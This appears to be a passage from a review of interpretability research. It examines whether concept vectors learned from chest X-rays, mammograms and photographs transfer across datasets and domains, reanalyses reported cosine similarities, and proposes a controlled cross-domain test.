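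Harmanani and colleagues trained a new model on bird photographs for what they call an external validation of MedCBR. The 86.1% result shows that the procedure works on photographs, but not that anything learned from breast images carried over. General CLIP without concepts did almost as well.

### Does a vector survive a change of dataset?

All of these studies learned new vectors for the new images. Reusing an old vector is a harder test. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, tried it on two chest X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert. Their network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it, so the vectors describe what is in the image and not what drives a diagnosis. They learned vectors for atelectasis from batches of 500 X-rays, half of them with the condition, and compared the vectors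 by cosine similarity:

| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Single vectors, both from NIH | 0.27 |
| Single vectors, both from CheXpert | 0.22 |
| Single vectors, one from each collection | 0.10 |
| Average NIH vector and average CheXpert vector | 0.41 |
| A single vector and a random vector | 0.00 |

Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the vectors generalise across datasets. The figures within each collection appear to include every vector's comparison with itself, which always gives 1, and this would explain much of the drop to 0.10 between collections. With ten vectors per collection, leaving out those comparisons lowers 0.27 to about 0.18 and 0.22 to about 0.13. Two vectors from the same collection would then be only slightly more similar than two from different collections.

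A standard correction estimates the similarity that would remain without this noise. It divides the similarity between the collections by the geometric mean of the similarities within them:

0.10 / √(0.18 × 0.13) ≈ 0.65

If the batches were independent, the underlying directions for atelectasis would be about 50 degrees apart, which is much closer than one would infer from 0.10 but still far from identical. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that sampling variance falls as the number of images grows, so an analyst should use large batches or average several vectors before attributing a disagreement to the dataset.

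Maksudov and colleagues also tested each vector's effect by adding it to an image's activations and reconstructing the image. They then measured how well the changed pixels overlapped with boxes drawn around the condition on NIH images, where a perfect overlap scores 1. For an enlarged heart, the average NIH vector scored 0.36 and the average CheXpert vector 0.22, so moving the vector from CheXpert to NIH images reduced the overlap. For atelectasis and for fluid around the lungs, both vectors scored below 0.06, which is too low to show whether the move reduced the overlap.

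In the closest equivalent on photographs, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors from ADE20k with vectors from Pascal and found an average similarity of about 0.08. That is close to the 0.10 for single X-ray vectors, but it doesn't show that vectors are equally fragile on both kinds of image. The photograph study doesn't report similarities between vectors from the same dataset, which are needed to correct for noise.

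Ramaswamy and colleagues also show how much a new probe set can change the explanation. They used a simple method that predicts the network's output from the concept labels. For the scene "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. They then labelled 123 units in the network with each dataset, and 60 units got very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Part of the disagreement may be because the datasets label different things, and an ice rink can't appear in an explanation if the probe set has no label for one.

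*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) isolates the effect of visual style. It tests one general image network, DINOv3, on two sets of images in different styles, with known properties such as an animal's position. Directions learned in one style predicted these properties with an average correlation of 0.91 on new images in the same style and 0.65 on images in the other style. Animal positions transferred better, with a correlation of about 0.76. In an untrained copy of the network, the average correlation across styles was 0.23, so most of the transfer depended on training.

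The method for extracting the vectors matters as well. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) took vectors for six colours from drawn shapes and used them to steer how three vision-language models perceived colour in 60 real photographs. Vectors from ordinary linear classifiers succeeded 3.7%, 61.1% and 3.7% of the time in the three models, and a variant with principal component analysis succeeded 32.2%, 92.0% and 16.3% of the time. Success rates differed between models by up to 76 percentage points, even with the same colours and photographs. A failed transfer from drawings to photographs in one model is therefore weak evidence about such transfers in general.

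### Which comparisons isolate the kind of image

Most of these comparisons changed several things along with the images:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ranking on skin, X-rays and Imagenette | Method and model family | Task, word list, and in some cases model size and layer |
| TextCAVs on ImageNet and MIMIC | Method and architecture | Vision-language model, concepts, classes and main check |
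| Mammogram-trained and ImageNet-trained networks, main test | Architecture, probe set and phrases | Labelling model |
| The same networks, appendix test with CLIP | Architecture, probe set, phrases and labelling model | Training with reports |
| Breast images and birds | Methods and general encoder | Concepts, number of classes and measure of success |
| Atelectasis in NIH and CheXpert | Network and method | Patients, scanners and labelling |
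| Objects in ADE20k and Pascal | Network and method | Scenes and labelling |

The two comparisons that kept the network and method fixed each stayed within one domain, X-rays in one and photographs in the other. In an appendix test, Salahuddin and colleagues came closest to changing only whether the images were medical or natural, but they changed the network's training images and analysed both networks on photographs.

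A direct test would need one network that handles both medical and natural images, and a concept that can be edited exactly in both, such as brightness or blur. The researcher would learn a concept vector from each domain, using probe sets of the same size, and measure how well each vector predicts the effect of the edit in both domains. Repeating this with several batches of images from each domain would separate sampling noise from the effect of the domain. The test couldn't cover concepts that exist in only one domain, such as nucleus texture or zebra stripes, so those would still need a separate check with edited images.
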